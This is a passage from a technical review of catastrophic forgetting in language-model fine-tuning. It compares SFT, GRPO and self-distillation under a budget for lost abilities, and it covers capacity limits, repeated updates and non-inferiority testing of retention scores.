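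Under a budget of 2 percentage points, GRPO would stay within the limit in five of the six cases and SFT in none. Removing GRPO's penalty for moving away from the original model made little difference, except for the Llama models on IFEval. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't compare each answer with the others, mostly showed about as little forgetting as those trained with GRPO but usually learned less. Chen and colleagues therefore attributed the low forgetting to the on-policy data.

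They also tested, on two Qwen models, how recently the training answers need to have been generated. SFT still caused heavy forgetting when it used correct answers that the original model had generated before training. When the current model generated a new set at the start of each epoch, SFT matched or beat ordinary SFT on the new skill with little or no forgetting. This is useful because generating answers in bulk once per epoch takes less compute than generating them at every step.

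Two of Chen and colleagues' findings fit the KL explanation less well. Across models, methods and skills, the correlation between KL divergence and the drop was only 0.52, so a straight-line fit would explain about 27% of the variation in the drop. In Llama-3.2-1B trained on MMLU, SFT on the model's own early answers had a smaller divergence than SFT on the larger model's answers (39 against 48) but a larger drop (34.6 against 28.9 pp). They estimated the divergence from only 100 examples, so noise may explain some of the mismatch. In a simulation with simple bell-shaped distributions, reinforcement learning also began to forget when the new task lay far from anything the starting model produced.

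When Chen and colleagues ran SFT on answers from the original model, cutting the learning rate from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ reduced forgetting, but the model did not reach the same new-task score even after ten epochs. They took this as evidence that SFT cannot improve on a new task without losing old abilities. Joshi and colleagues later disputed that conclusion.

### Self-distillation from an example answer

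Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and many skills have only examples. Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) makes on-policy training possible with examples alone. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the fact that a model often answers a question much better when its prompt includes a worked answer. The model plays two roles, a student that sees only the question and a teacher that also sees the example. For each training question:

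1. The student writes an answer ŷ to the question x.
2. The teacher reads the question, the example answer c and the instruction to give an answer of its own. It doesn't write anything. At each position in the student's answer, it supplies its probabilities for the next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities at each position toward the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights move slightly toward the student's.

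The loss is the average, over answers ŷ that the student writes, of

Σₜ KL( π_teacher(· | x, c, ŷ₁ … ŷₜ₋₁) ‖ π_student(· | x, ŷ₁ … ŷₜ₋₁) )

and the teacher's weights follow

θ_teacher ← (1 − α) · θ_teacher + α · θ_student

with α usually between 0.01 and 0.05. The paper derives the method with the student first in the KL divergence, but its authors found that putting the teacher first worked better in practice.

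Suppose the student, after reasoning through a multiple-choice question, gives options A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The teacher, which has seen the example, gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The gradient on the student's token scores is the student's probabilities minus the teacher's, (0.4, −0.5, 0.1), so the step raises B and lowers the others. Earlier in the answer, where the student chose an ordinary linking word to which the teacher gives the same probability, the difference is close to zero and training changes almost nothing. SFT would push the model toward the example's exact wording there too.

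The teacher has to be good and stay close to the original model. On tool use, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the tasks unaided and 100% when it saw the example. With the example, its KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model after SFT. In the main results, also for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, retention is the average of six tests, and all figures are in percentage points.

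| New skill | SFT gain | SFT drop | SDFT gain | SDFT drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.1 | 12.1 | 38.1 | 1.0 |
| Tool use | 20.3 | 9.5 | 27.7 | 0.1 |
| Medical questions | 5.4 | 5.3 | 10.1 | 0.1 |

SDFT gained more and lost far less on all three. It also taught facts better. After training on questions about natural disasters in 2025, which the original model had no information about, the SDFT model answered 89% fully correctly and the SFT model 80%. On questions that used those facts indirectly, the scores were 98% and 80%. On tool use, SFT on answers the teacher had written in advance did better than ordinary SFT but worse than SDFT, so the good teacher alone didn't account for the improvement.

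SDFT can also use examples that contain only a final answer. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length before answering, on medical examples of this kind. SFT cut its accuracy on the task from 31.2% to 23.5% and made its answers shorter, while SDFT raised accuracy to 43.7%.

SDFT depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. On chemistry, it did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-weight model, but it did about 4 points better at 7 billion weights and 7 points better at 14 billion. It did not work well for turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons step by step. The student sometimes learned to use phrases such as "Based on the text..." when it had been given no text, and the team had to exclude the first few tokens from the loss to prevent this.

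The table is less useful to a developer with a budget for lost abilities because Shenfeld and colleagues chose each method's settings by the best validation score on the new skill and ignored retention. This rule can pick an SFT run that gains one extra point on the new skill but loses ten points on existing abilities.

### The reruns with gentler settings

Joshi and colleagues repeated the tool-use comparison with the released data. Their SDFT run gained 26.1 pp and lost 0.6 pp. The higher-rate SFT run in the earlier table of learning rates matched that gain but lost 10.7 pp, close to the published results. The lower-rate run in the same table lost only 1.4 pp, and its gain was smaller by about one question on the 97-question test. Its settings, a learning rate of 1 and a batch size of 16, were within the grid that Shenfeld and colleagues had searched, so a selection rule that considered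 retention could have chosen them.

Joshi and colleagues had trouble reproducing as much SFT forgetting on chemistry as the SDFT paper reports, even when they chose runs by new-task score alone, and they don't know why.

Joshi and colleagues also reran four of the settings in Chen and colleagues' study. Changing only the learning rate and batch size again removed most of SFT's forgetting, and on MMLU with the 8B model it turned a 33.0 pp drop into a 0.55 pp improvement. They also reran GRPO, and that comparison is less one-sided.

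| New skill | Model | Gentler SFT: gain | Drop | GRPO: gain | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B | 12.1 | −0.6 | 12.0 | 1.2 |
| IFEval | Llama-3.1-8B | 18.2 | 1.6 | 21.4 | 2.0 |
| MMLU | Llama-3.2-1B | 6.2 | 2.7 | 8.7 | 0.1 |
| IFEval | Llama-3.2-1B | 24.6 | 3.9 | 21.6 | 0.3 |

Under a budget of 2 pp, GRPO and SFT tie in the first row and GRPO does better in the other three. On the 1B model neither SFT run meets the budget, and on IFEval with the 8B model GRPO gains 3.2 pp more while just meeting it. With a budget of 4 pp, SFT would do better in the last row. Joshi and colleagues picked these SFT runs as examples of good retention, so a search aimed at a particular budget might find better ones. It might also find better GRPO runs, since they used one main GRPO configuration.

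They left Countdown out because the released SFT examples contain no reasoning. GRPO's lead was largest on Countdown, with a gain of 60.4 pp against 25.5 pp for the 8B model, and nobody yet knows how much of that lead careful tuning would remove.

### Gains at budgets of 2 and 3 pp

Joshi and colleagues' experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct give the fairest comparison for a developer with a budget, because they tried both methods with the same grid of learning rates and batch sizes and the same nine retention tests. SDFT had twice as many candidate runs because they also tried two values of α for it. The table gives the largest gain for each budget, in percentage points, with the standard deviation over three seeds.

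| New skill | Method | Budget of 2 pp | Budget of 3 pp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | SFT | 34.6 ± 1.2 | 35.6 ± 2.2 |
| Chemistry | SDFT | 31.2 ± 1.8 | 36.0 ± 0.5 |
| Tool use | SFT | 25.1 ± 1.2 | 28.5 ± 2.6 |
| Tool use | SDFT | 27.1 ± 2.6 | 28.5 ± 2.6 |
| Bar exam | SFT | 7.3 ± 0.3 | 7.3 ± 0.3 |
| Bar exam | SDFT | 8.6 ± 1.2 | 18.5 ± 1.9 |

SFT and SDFT perform similarly on chemistry and tool use. With a 2 pp budget for lost abilities, SFT is ahead on chemistry and SDFT is slightly ahead on tool use. With a 3 pp budget, they are about equal on both. On the bar exam, they are close at 2 pp, but SDFT gains 11.2 pp more than SFT at 3 pp.

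SFT's larger gains came with the greatest loss of other abilities when the new skill was the bar exam. Without a budget, the SFT run with the highest gain minus drop gained 23.3 pp and lost 9.9, while the corresponding SDFT run gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. Mathematics accounted for about two-fifths of the difference in retention, more than any other ability. SFT lowered the mathematics score by 19 pp and SDFT by 2. SDFT doesn't protect every ability equally, though. Both runs lowered instruction following by about 23 pp, so a cap on that loss alone would have ruled out both.

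With the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the runs with the best gain minus drop show a similar division.

| New skill | SFT gain | SFT drop | SDFT gain | SDFT drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 26.5 | 1.3 | 29.8 | 3.1 |
| Tool use | 7.6 | 1.6 | 6.9 | 2.0 |
| Bar exam | 19.9 | 5.3 | 24.6 | 3.0 |

Joshi and colleagues didn't choose these runs to fit a budget, so the runs don't show the largest gain possible within one. SDFT again gained more and forgot less on the bar exam, but on chemistry its larger gain came with more forgetting.

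### Separating the data from the learning rate

Comparisons of SFT with reinforcement learning change several things at once. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) varied only the source of the answers, the order of the two models in the KL divergence, and the learning rate. They trained small students, mainly Llama-3.2-1B models, to imitate a larger teacher that already had the new skill, using either the teacher's answers or the student's own. The skills were answering medical questions, answering science questions and solving Countdown puzzles.

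At a learning rate of 1, average scores on seven old tests changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. At a rate of 5, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. Both results were similar whether the student trained on its own answers or the teacher's. With finer steps in the learning rate on Countdown, the student forgot slightly less when trained on the teacher's answers in nearly every comparison. The best accuracy on the new skills was 72% with the student's answers and 73% with the teacher's.

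This is the strongest evidence against the view that on-policy data are what protect old abilities, but it isn't a direct test of ordinary SFT. The students learned from the teacher's full probabilities at each position, which carry more information than a single example token. The teacher also came from the same model family, so its answers may have been closer to the students' own than an unrelated model's would be. The students had at most 1.5 billion weights.

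Models that learned from their own answers scored 10 to 15% higher on a harder version of Countdown that they had not trained on, though that lead didn't reliably survive a later round of reinforcement learning. In another test, the teacher reasoned in Spanish. Students that trained on their own answers with the student first in the KL divergence mostly kept replying in English, while students trained with the other combinations of answer source and KL order switched almost entirely to Spanish. This difference may matter to a developer who wants another model's skill without its habits, even if the average retention scores are the same.

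### How much of the on-policy claim survives

The link between KL divergence and forgetting is compatible with the reruns. Shenfeld and colleagues argued that forgetting depends on how far the model's outputs move, whatever the method, and a gentler SFT run may move them less. Joshi and colleagues don't report KL divergence for their runs, so this remains a guess. Shenfeld and colleagues' claim that SFT can't learn a new skill well without moving the outputs far is weaker, because Joshi and colleagues found SFT runs that did so for chemistry and tool use.

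Two results still conflict directly. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their SFT sweep on chemistry with 7B and 14B models and found that high accuracy always came with a large loss of general ability. Joshi and colleagues gained 34.6 pp and lost 1.4 pp on a 7B model from the same family, using a learning rate and batch size that were both in Shenfeld and colleagues' grid. The retention suites differ, with six tests in one study and nine in the other, but this is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

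Theory still favours on-policy training. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), for example, proves that in an idealised model of reasoning, self-distillation preserves earlier solution paths, while SFT overwrites some that conflict with the new knowledge. This result shows how forgetting could arise, but a developer can't use it to predict whether a given SFT run will lose 1 pp or 10.

SDFT still has a practical advantage over SFT because it is less sensitive to the learning rate. In Joshi and colleagues' sweeps, the range of learning rates between a mild drop of 2 pp and a catastrophic drop of 12 pp was wider for SDFT, and SDFT lost less than SFT even beyond that point. A developer who can do only a few training runs is therefore less likely to end up with a catastrophic drop. But choosing SDFT's settings still requires retention tests. On the bar exam, choosing them by new-task score alone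 increased the gain by 0.1 pp and the drop by 3.1 pp.

The extra computation and time are moderate. Shenfeld and colleagues put SDFT at about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and four times the training time. Joshi and colleagues measured 1.9 times the work for training and 1.3 times end to end, since scoring the old abilities takes the same work for both methods. Searching over two values of α doubles the number of runs, so a full search would take about 2.6 times the work of one for SFT. Fixing α at 0.01 avoids this, though the best value varied between skills.

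A teacher that learns from its own student can also go wrong. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced a related method, SDPO, in which the teacher sees feedback on the student's answer rather than seeing an example. After training on coding problems, SDPO had a better trade-off between gain and forgetting than GRPO. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, found the opposite when they trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. The model learned the first two skills faster with SDPO than with GRPO, but its tool-use score ended at 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any training. With GRPO, the model finished above its original score in every category.

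When the teacher's weights moved 5% of the way toward the student's at each step, SDPO collapsed after the third skill. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a loop in which small errors and formatting habits pass from student to teacher and back, growing each time. Joshi and colleagues' best SDFT runs for chemistry and the bar exam used the same 5% rate without collapsing, but each run trained on only one skill, for two epochs.

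These results suggest that a developer with example answers try SFT first, because it takes the least compute and is often sufficient. SDFT may be worth the extra compute if SFT's best gain within the budget is much smaller than its best gain outside it. On the bar exam with a 3 pp budget, that gap was 16 pp, and SDFT recovered 11 pp of it. On tool use with the same budget, there was no gap, because the SFT run with the largest gain already met the budget. If the skill has an automatic checker, as mathematics and tool use do, GRPO is also worth trying, especially for small models.

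Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with SDFT on only three skills and two sizes of one model family, and they always trained all the weights, so it is unknown whether the comparison would look the same with LoRA. Their paper records two clarifications from the researchers who developed SDFT, about the learning rate in one experiment and about the order of the models in the KL divergence. Neither is relevant to whether a gentler SFT run can match SDFT.

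## When the budget cannot be met: full models and repeated updates

Sometimes a developer tries lower learning rates, replay and on-policy training, and every run within the budget still gains too little to be worth shipping. Joshi and colleagues came close to this on the bar exam, where their best SFT run within a budget of 2 or 3 percentage points gained less than a third as much as their best run without a budget.

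When no run meets the budget, two simple explanations are worth ruling out first. The search may have skipped good settings, such as a learning rate below the lowest one in the grid, or the budget may be smaller than the measurement error, so that good runs fail by chance. If neither is the case, the model may lack the capacity for the skill, further training may no longer help, or earlier updates may already have used up the budget.

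### A model with no room left

Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits per weight, or 1.5 to 3 megabytes for a model with six million weights. Developers who want the best model for a given amount of pretraining compute use about 7 to 20 tokens per weight. But a developer pays for pretraining once and pays to run the model on every request. To make a model cheap to run, it can make sense to choose a smaller one and pretrain it for far longer, on up to 60,000 tokens per weight. At that ratio, a model with 600 million weights trains on 36 trillion tokens. Small models pretrained this long are the most likely to be nearly full.

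To see what happens to a full model, Marek and colleagues pretrained a six-million-weight model on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 per weight, and another on only 20 tokens per weight. They then fine-tuned both on Spanish, with a KL penalty on self-generated text to protect their English. The lightly pretrained model improved its Spanish while its English loss stayed about the same. The heavily pretrained model lost some English for every improvement in Spanish, and changing λ only moved it along that tradeoff.

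Rofin and colleagues found that long pretraining can also make a model more fragile by increasing the curvature of the loss around its weights. A lower learning rate might fix that. But Marek and colleagues also trained the small model from scratch on mixtures of English and Spanish until its loss stopped falling, and no mixture gave it a low loss on both languages at once. This is better evidence of a capacity limit, because a model trained on both languages from the start has no earlier learning to overwrite.

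In further comparisons, longer pretraining led to more forgetting when model size was fixed, and larger models forgot less than smaller ones that had reached the same pretraining loss. In the sweep of λ described earlier, the full models either reached the target loss on Spanish but forgot severely, or kept more of their English but still missed the target after 100 epochs. A developer who sees the same pattern, with no useful run in between, has good reason to suspect that the model is full.

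Replay is still worth trying before concluding that the model lacks capacity. When Marek and colleagues taught mathematics to models of many sizes, a KL penalty with λ = 10 removed most of the forgetting and had a much larger effect than model size. Most of their models had at most 46 million weights, and they used size and pretraining loss as stand-ins for capacity, so nobody can yet tell from a model's size and training data how much capacity it has left. A heavily pretrained model may also lose more English than a lightly pretrained one and still be better at it, because it starts with a lower English loss.

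### Skills that need different weights

Nair and colleagues explain in mathematical terms why forgetting is usually unavoidable. Suppose a model has a single weight θ, with these losses on the old and new tasks:

L_old = 2θ²

L_new = ½(θ − 3)²

The old loss is lowest at θ = 0 and the new loss at θ = 3, so no value of θ is best for both. Any move from 0 towards 3 raises the old loss. Training only on the new task moves θ to 3, where the old loss is 18.

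If the developer accepts a rise of 0.5 in the old loss, θ can move to 0.5, and the new loss falls from 4.5 to 3.125. With a budget of zero, the model can't learn anything, but a very small budget helps a lot for its size. A rise of 0.02 lets θ reach 0.1 and lowers the new loss by 0.295. The budget of 0.5 is 25 times larger but brings less than five times the improvement.

If we add a second weight φ that the old task doesn't use, the new loss becomes ½(θ + φ − 3)². Setting θ = 0 and φ = 3 makes both losses zero, which is the simplest case of spare capacity. Marek and colleagues argue that a large enough model can learn new data without changing its predictions on old data. Nair and colleagues think that real tasks rarely share a best setting of the weights. Both could be right, since whether a shared setting exists depends on the model and the skills.

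Extra weights can't resolve every conflict. If the old behaviour is to refuse a certain request and the new examples show the model answering it, no model can do both for the same prompt. The developer has to decide which behaviour to keep, and either remove those examples or stop counting the change as a loss.

Nair and colleagues also measure forgetting against the lowest loss that any weights could reach on each task, whereas a forgetting budget measures it against the original model. The original model is seldom the best possible at every old ability. In the one-weight example, moving θ from −0.5 to 0 improves both tasks. Training can therefore sometimes meet a zero budget, as it did when Joshi and colleagues trained an 8B Llama model on MMLU, even though zero forgetting in the theoretical sense is impossible in general.

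### Does a larger model forget less?

Outside the controlled experiments of Marek and colleagues, the evidence on model size is mixed. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) reports that larger models consistently forgot less. On language pairs left out of the fine-tuning data, Qwen2.5-7B lost much less than the 0.5B version. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that larger models forgot more. The paper suggests that larger models have the advantage mainly when the new dataset is large, as in continued pretraining.

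Thede and colleagues found no consistent relation between model size and forgetting for most of the abilities they tested, though smaller models did lose more of their ability to cite sources. In Shenfeld and colleagues' chemistry sweeps, larger models started with better general abilities but had the same trade-off between learning and forgetting.

Joshi and colleagues repeated their sweeps on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Some settings still caused catastrophic forgetting, while others gained about as much as those settings and lost little. They conclude that limited capacity alone can't explain catastrophic forgetting. On the bar exam, the SFT run with the largest gain minus drop lost about half as much on average at 14B as at 7B, but some abilities did no better than at 7B. The changes below are in percentage points.

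| Ability | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | −22.9 | −2.2 |
| Writing code | −14.7 | +7.0 |
| Mathematics | −19.4 | −19.6 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | −10.9 | −17.7 |

The two runs also used different learning rates, 5 for the smaller model and 4 for the larger, so size isn't the only possible cause of the differences. A developer who moves to a larger model has to repeat the search and the tests for each ability.

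### More training for less gain

A model with spare capacity can still gain little from further training. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this in *ReAD* using distillation, where a small model learns to imitate a larger one. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Each run used a fixed number of training tokens on one ability, such as mathematics or tool use, and they then tested all eight abilities in their suite.

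The abilities that improved most gained more between 20 and 80 million training tokens than between 80 and 150 million. The harm to other abilities kept growing. At 150 million tokens, the trained ability had gained an average of 4.8 points and the others had lost an average of 1.6. Cheng and colleagues call the extra tokens "budget waste", where the budget is the number of training tokens, not the accepted loss.

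Their remedy, ReAD, changes what the model trains on as training proceeds. It divides training into 20 steps and estimates before each one which mixture of abilities will help the intended task most, with a penalty for harm to other abilities that the task needs. At 150 million tokens, it matched the gain of 4.8 points and cut the average loss on other abilities to 0.4 points. The best fixed mixture found by search gained 4.7 points and lost 0.7, so most of the reduction in harm came from training on several abilities instead of one.

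A forgetting budget doesn't prevent this kind of waste. Suppose three checkpoints of one run have these invented scores:

| Training tokens | Gain (pp) | Drop (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 6 | 0.5 |
| 80 million | 10 | 1.5 |
| 150 million | 11 | 3.5 |

With a budget of 4 pp, the budget rule picks the last checkpoint, although its final 1 pp gain in the new skill came with a 2 pp loss in old abilities. By the formula given earlier, that trade raises the overall success rate only if more than two-thirds of requests need the new skill. Comparing each checkpoint with the one before it shows where to stop, even when the budget would allow further training.

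The training loss won't show this. In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) taught a model about eight Python libraries, one at a time. The model gained about 10.7 points on libraries where it had initially scored below 28%, but only 2.7 points on the one where it had scored 31.1%, even though the training loss fell normally there too. One library is thin evidence for a threshold near 30%, but the result is a good reason to test the new skill itself.

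### Small losses over many updates

A company rarely updates a model only once. Suppose it starts with a model that scores 70% on the retention suite, and accepts each update if the score falls by no more than 1 pp from the previous version. Ten updates that each lose 1 pp will all pass, and the model will end at 60%. Adding up the steps gives

old(0) − old(K) = Σₖ [old(k − 1) − old(k)] ≤ K · ε

so the permitted loss grows with the number of updates K. Measuring every version against the original model instead requires

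old(0) − old(k) ≤ ε for every k

With ε = 1 pp, the second of those ten updates already fails, and the score never falls below 69%.

Medical researchers call the same problem biocreep. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is worse than the existing one by more than a set margin. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* shows how four such trials in a row could lead to treatments 10, 20, 30 and 40% less effective than the original. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, recommends basing the margin at least partly on the original drug's results against a placebo. The equivalent for a language model is to keep the original model's scores as the reference.

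Small losses added up in this way when O'Neill and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B their twenty invented facts, merging each update into the weights before the next. The model's average score on 100 unrelated questions about mathematics, general knowledge and answer format fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. That is 0.94 pp per update, so the average update would have stayed within a 1 pp cap measured against the previous version. A drop that size is less than one question on this test, so it is almost impossible to detect on its own.

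How well the model retained earlier facts depended more on how later facts were taught than on how the earlier ones had been. When O'Neill and colleagues taught the model ten later facts by repeating one sentence for each, it answered 8 to 9% of questions about an earlier fact correctly. When they used 24 varied examples for each later fact, it answered 44 to 48% correctly. The repeated sentences also changed the weights more, which may explain part of the difference. Keeping each update at right angles to earlier ones, as gradient projection does, didn't clearly help. Accuracy on the harder questions was 46.7% with that constraint and 44.4% without it.

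Gentle training settings can limit forgetting over a short sequence of skills. Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry and then on tool use. With a learning rate of 5 for both, the model reached 64.3% on tool use but lost much of its chemistry and some general ability. When they changed only the tool-use stage, to a rate of 1 and batches of 16, plain SFT preserved both about as well as self-distillation did. They then added the bar exam as a third skill, training for two epochs on each skill, and again found no catastrophic forgetting. Elsewhere in the paper, they use that label for drops above 12 pp, so the result doesn't show that the whole sequence would fit a budget of 2 or 3 pp. They leave open how to choose settings for a sequence, especially when the later skills aren't known in advance.

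A developer who expects several updates therefore has to divide the budget among them. If the first update loses 2 pp of a 2 pp budget, later updates cannot lose anything. Splitting 2 pp evenly over ten updates allows 0.2 pp each, which is too little to measure reliably. Limits on the total loss, such as 1 pp after five updates and 2 pp after ten, are more practical. The developer also has to add each new skill to the retention suite once it ships, with its score at that point as the reference.

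A developer who has kept the training data can also go back to the original model and train it on all the new skills together. Nair and colleagues treat this joint training as the standard that a sequence of updates should match. Their method matches it exactly when every loss is quadratic, whatever the order of the tasks. It does this by storing a table of curvatures whose size doesn't grow with the number of tasks. For a language model, the table would be far too large and the losses aren't quadratic, so training on the pooled data is the realistic option. If even the pooled run can't meet the budget, tuning the sequence of updates is unlikely to help.

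Repeated updates can also fail by making each new skill harder to learn. Liu and colleagues' in-cell method works on models that store each weight as one of 16 levels, and it allows only changes small enough that each weight still rounds to its stored level. They taught an 8B model six sets of facts in turn, replaying earlier material throughout and renewing the room for changes after every second set. At the end, the model's recall of each earlier set was at least 92.8% of what it had been when the model first learned that set. But its recall of each new set, measured just after training, fell over the sequence from 76.1% to 37.6% in one run and from 81.8% to 44.7% in another. General ability also declined. In the first run, the HellaSwag score fell 13.7 points, 8.2 of them by the end of the first set.

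### A larger model, a larger budget or a separate model

When the search has failed for good reasons, the developer can change the model, the budget or the way users reach the new skill.

Moving to a larger model can work even if that model forgets just as much, because it starts from a higher level. Suppose a company uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and wants to add the bar exam. After SFT, Joshi and colleagues' 14B model scored 76.5% on the bar exam, 26.7 pp above the untouched 7B model, and 60.8% on the old abilities, 1.1 pp below it. That meets a 2 pp budget, which the 7B runs could meet only with far smaller gains. Each ability still needs its own check, since the 14B model's mathematics score after training was 15.7 pp below the untouched 7B model's. With self-distillation, mathematics stayed level and the average on old abilities was 1.3 pp higher than the 7B model's, but instruction following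 was 9.6 pp lower. The larger model also has twice as many weights to run for every request.

A larger budget is reasonable if enough users need the skill. The 7B SFT run that gained 23.3 pp and lost 9.9 pp raises the overall success rate only if at least 30% of requests are like the bar exam. For the self-distillation run that gained 18.5 pp within a budget of 3 pp, that threshold is at most 14%. Any drop in how often the model refuses dangerous requests would still need its own cap.

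The last option is to leave the general model unchanged and put the skill in a second model, or in a LoRA adapter that the software applies only to requests that need it. Merging the adapter into the weights would bring the losses back for everyone. If the software wrongly sends 2% of ordinary requests to a version with an average drop of 9.9 pp, the average drop across all ordinary requests is about 0.2 pp. If it fails to send 5% of the legal questions to that version, the gain on legal questions falls from 23.3 to 22.1 pp.

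Each adapter starts from the original model, so losses don't build up from one skill to the next, and the developer can remove one skill without affecting the others. This works less well for requests that need both an old ability and the new skill, such as a legal question that asks for an answer in a strict format. Those requests go to the specialised version, with all its losses, so the developer still needs a loss budget for that version.

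## Checking and comparing results at a fixed budget

The highest-scoring run in a search usually looks better than it is, because every measured score contains some luck and picking the highest score tends to favor lucky runs. A developer therefore has to check the chosen run again before shipping it. Comparing two training methods by their best runs has the same problem.

### The luck of the winning run

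In Joshi and colleagues' tool-use experiment, the gain of the chosen SFT run had a standard deviation of 2.6 pp between seeds, so an average over three seeds has a standard deviation of about 1.5 pp. If the 21 SFT settings they tried were all equally good and their averages differed only by independent noise of this size, the best one would look 2.8 pp better than it is, on average. They tried 42 settings for self-distillation, where the same noise would make the best one look 3.3 pp better than it is. The larger search alone would therefore give self-distillation a lead of about 0.4 pp. Real settings differ in quality, which makes the effect smaller.

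Luck also affects the measured drop. Suppose five runs each have a true average drop of 2.5 pp, the budget is 2 pp, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.6 pp. Each run has a 20% chance of passing by mistake, and there is about a two in three chance that at least one does. Runs that exceed the budget also tend to gain more than runs within it, so the budget rule will often select them.

Splitting the questions into validation and test sets removes the luck that comes from the questions. Joshi and colleagues chose among runs using 100 chemistry questions and reported the result on 407 others. For the bar exam, they used 230 questions to choose and 920 to report. Luck in the seeds is different, because a developer whose lucky seed produced a better model can ship that model and keep the advantage. But testing whether a setting or method is better requires new runs with new seeds.

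Joshi and colleagues used the same 97 tool-use questions to choose runs and to report results, so their tool-use gains are probably somewhat too high. For their other tests, choosing and reporting on the same full set of questions led to the same conclusions about the methods. A developer with a small test can also choose on one half and score on the other, then swap the halves and average the two scores. The average measures the search procedure rather than any single run, because the two halves may favour different runs.

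Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, recommend separating tuning from evaluation more strictly. Researchers usually tune and evaluate a method on the same sequence of tasks, which overstates how well it would do on anything new. Cha and Cho tune on one sequence, then apply the settings unchanged to a second sequence built from different data. A developer who adds skills regularly could similarly tune on chemistry, then check how well the same settings work when training for the bar exam.

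### Testing a drop against a margin

Suppose a fine-tuned model answers 2,000 questions that test its old abilities, and the budget allows accuracy to drop by 2 percentage points (pp). It gets 110 questions wrong that the original model got right, and 90 right that the original got wrong, so the measured drop is 1 pp. Is the model within budget?

A common approach is to test whether the two models differ at all. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, describes the usual tool, McNemar's exact test, which counts only the questions where one model succeeds and the other fails. If the models were equally good, each of these questions would be equally likely to favour either one. A split of 110 to 90, for example, is not significant, because a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time. But a test with few questions can miss a real difference, so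 a developer could pass any model by using few enough.

Non-inferiority testing, the method behind the drug trials mentioned earlier, reverses the burden of proof. As *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) sets it out, the starting assumption is that the new model is worse than the old one by an unacceptable amount, and the data have to rule that out. With d for the measured drop, f for the share of answers that changed between right and wrong, and n for the number of questions, the highest drop that is still plausible is about

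upper limit = d + 1.645 · √(f/n)

The model passes if the upper limit is below the budget ε. The factor 1.645 gives a 5% chance of passing a model whose true drop equals the budget. In the example, f is 10%, the standard error is 0.71 pp and the upper limit is 2.2 pp. The model fails because this limit exceeds the budget, although the measured drop is half the budget and not statistically significant.

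With a very large test, by contrast, a drop can be statistically significant and still fit the budget. If 2,600 of 50,000 answers turn from right to wrong and 2,400 turn from wrong to right, accuracy drops by 0.4 pp. This drop is highly significant, with a chance of about 0.5% under the coin-toss assumption, but its upper limit is only 0.6 pp, so the model meets a budget of 1 pp.

Both models have to answer the same questions, because a hard question is hard for both and its difficulty cancels out in the comparison. With accuracy near 70%, using two separate groups of 2,000 questions would raise the standard error of the drop from 0.71 pp to 1.4 pp, and matching the paired precision would take about four times as many questions.

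Doctors use the same procedure. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) cites the CAP-IT trial, which tested lower doses and shorter courses of amoxicillin for children with pneumonia. The protocol allowed a difference of up to 8 percentage points. The measured difference was 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to 3.9, so the whole interval was within the limit.

The developer has to choose the margin before seeing the scores. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that make decisions, defines the margin as the largest difference that doesn't matter in practice. It uses 2 points, based on the difference a test of 2,000 questions can detect, and recommends a smaller margin where mistakes are more serious. For a forgetting budget, the margin is ε, and the developer should make the test large enough to detect a difference of that size. If someone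 picks the margin after seeing the scores, *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) recommends splitting the data, using one part to set the margin and the other to test against it.

### A non-inferiority check on a converted model

*Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (Shapiro, 2026) applied this kind of check to a drastic change in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small model with 24 layers. Shapiro trained the middle 12 layers to run several times in a row, with each pass working out one more step of a puzzle. To test whether general ability had survived, Shapiro compared four saved versions with the original on two sets of science questions, ARC-Easy (5,197 questions) and ARC-Challenge (2,590). Each version ran its middle layers once, as the original does. Shapiro fixed the margin at 3 points in advance.

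All eight comparisons passed. The only drop that was significant before correction was on ARC-Easy, where the number of right answers fell from 3,976 to 3,962, or 0.27 percentage points (p = 0.0385). Shapiro multiplied this p-value by eight, a Bonferroni correction for the eight comparisons, which raised it to 0.308.

That p-value appears to come from a test for any difference. McNemar's test gives exactly 0.0385 when 27 answers turn wrong and 13 turn right, a net loss of 14. The correction makes it easier to conclude that nothing was lost in such a test, but harder to pass a test against a margin, where the developer needs a small p-value. Shapiro's conclusion holds either way. With 40 changed answers, the upper limit on the loss is 0.5 pp, or 0.6 pp after correcting for eight comparisons, so the model would have met a margin of 1 pp.

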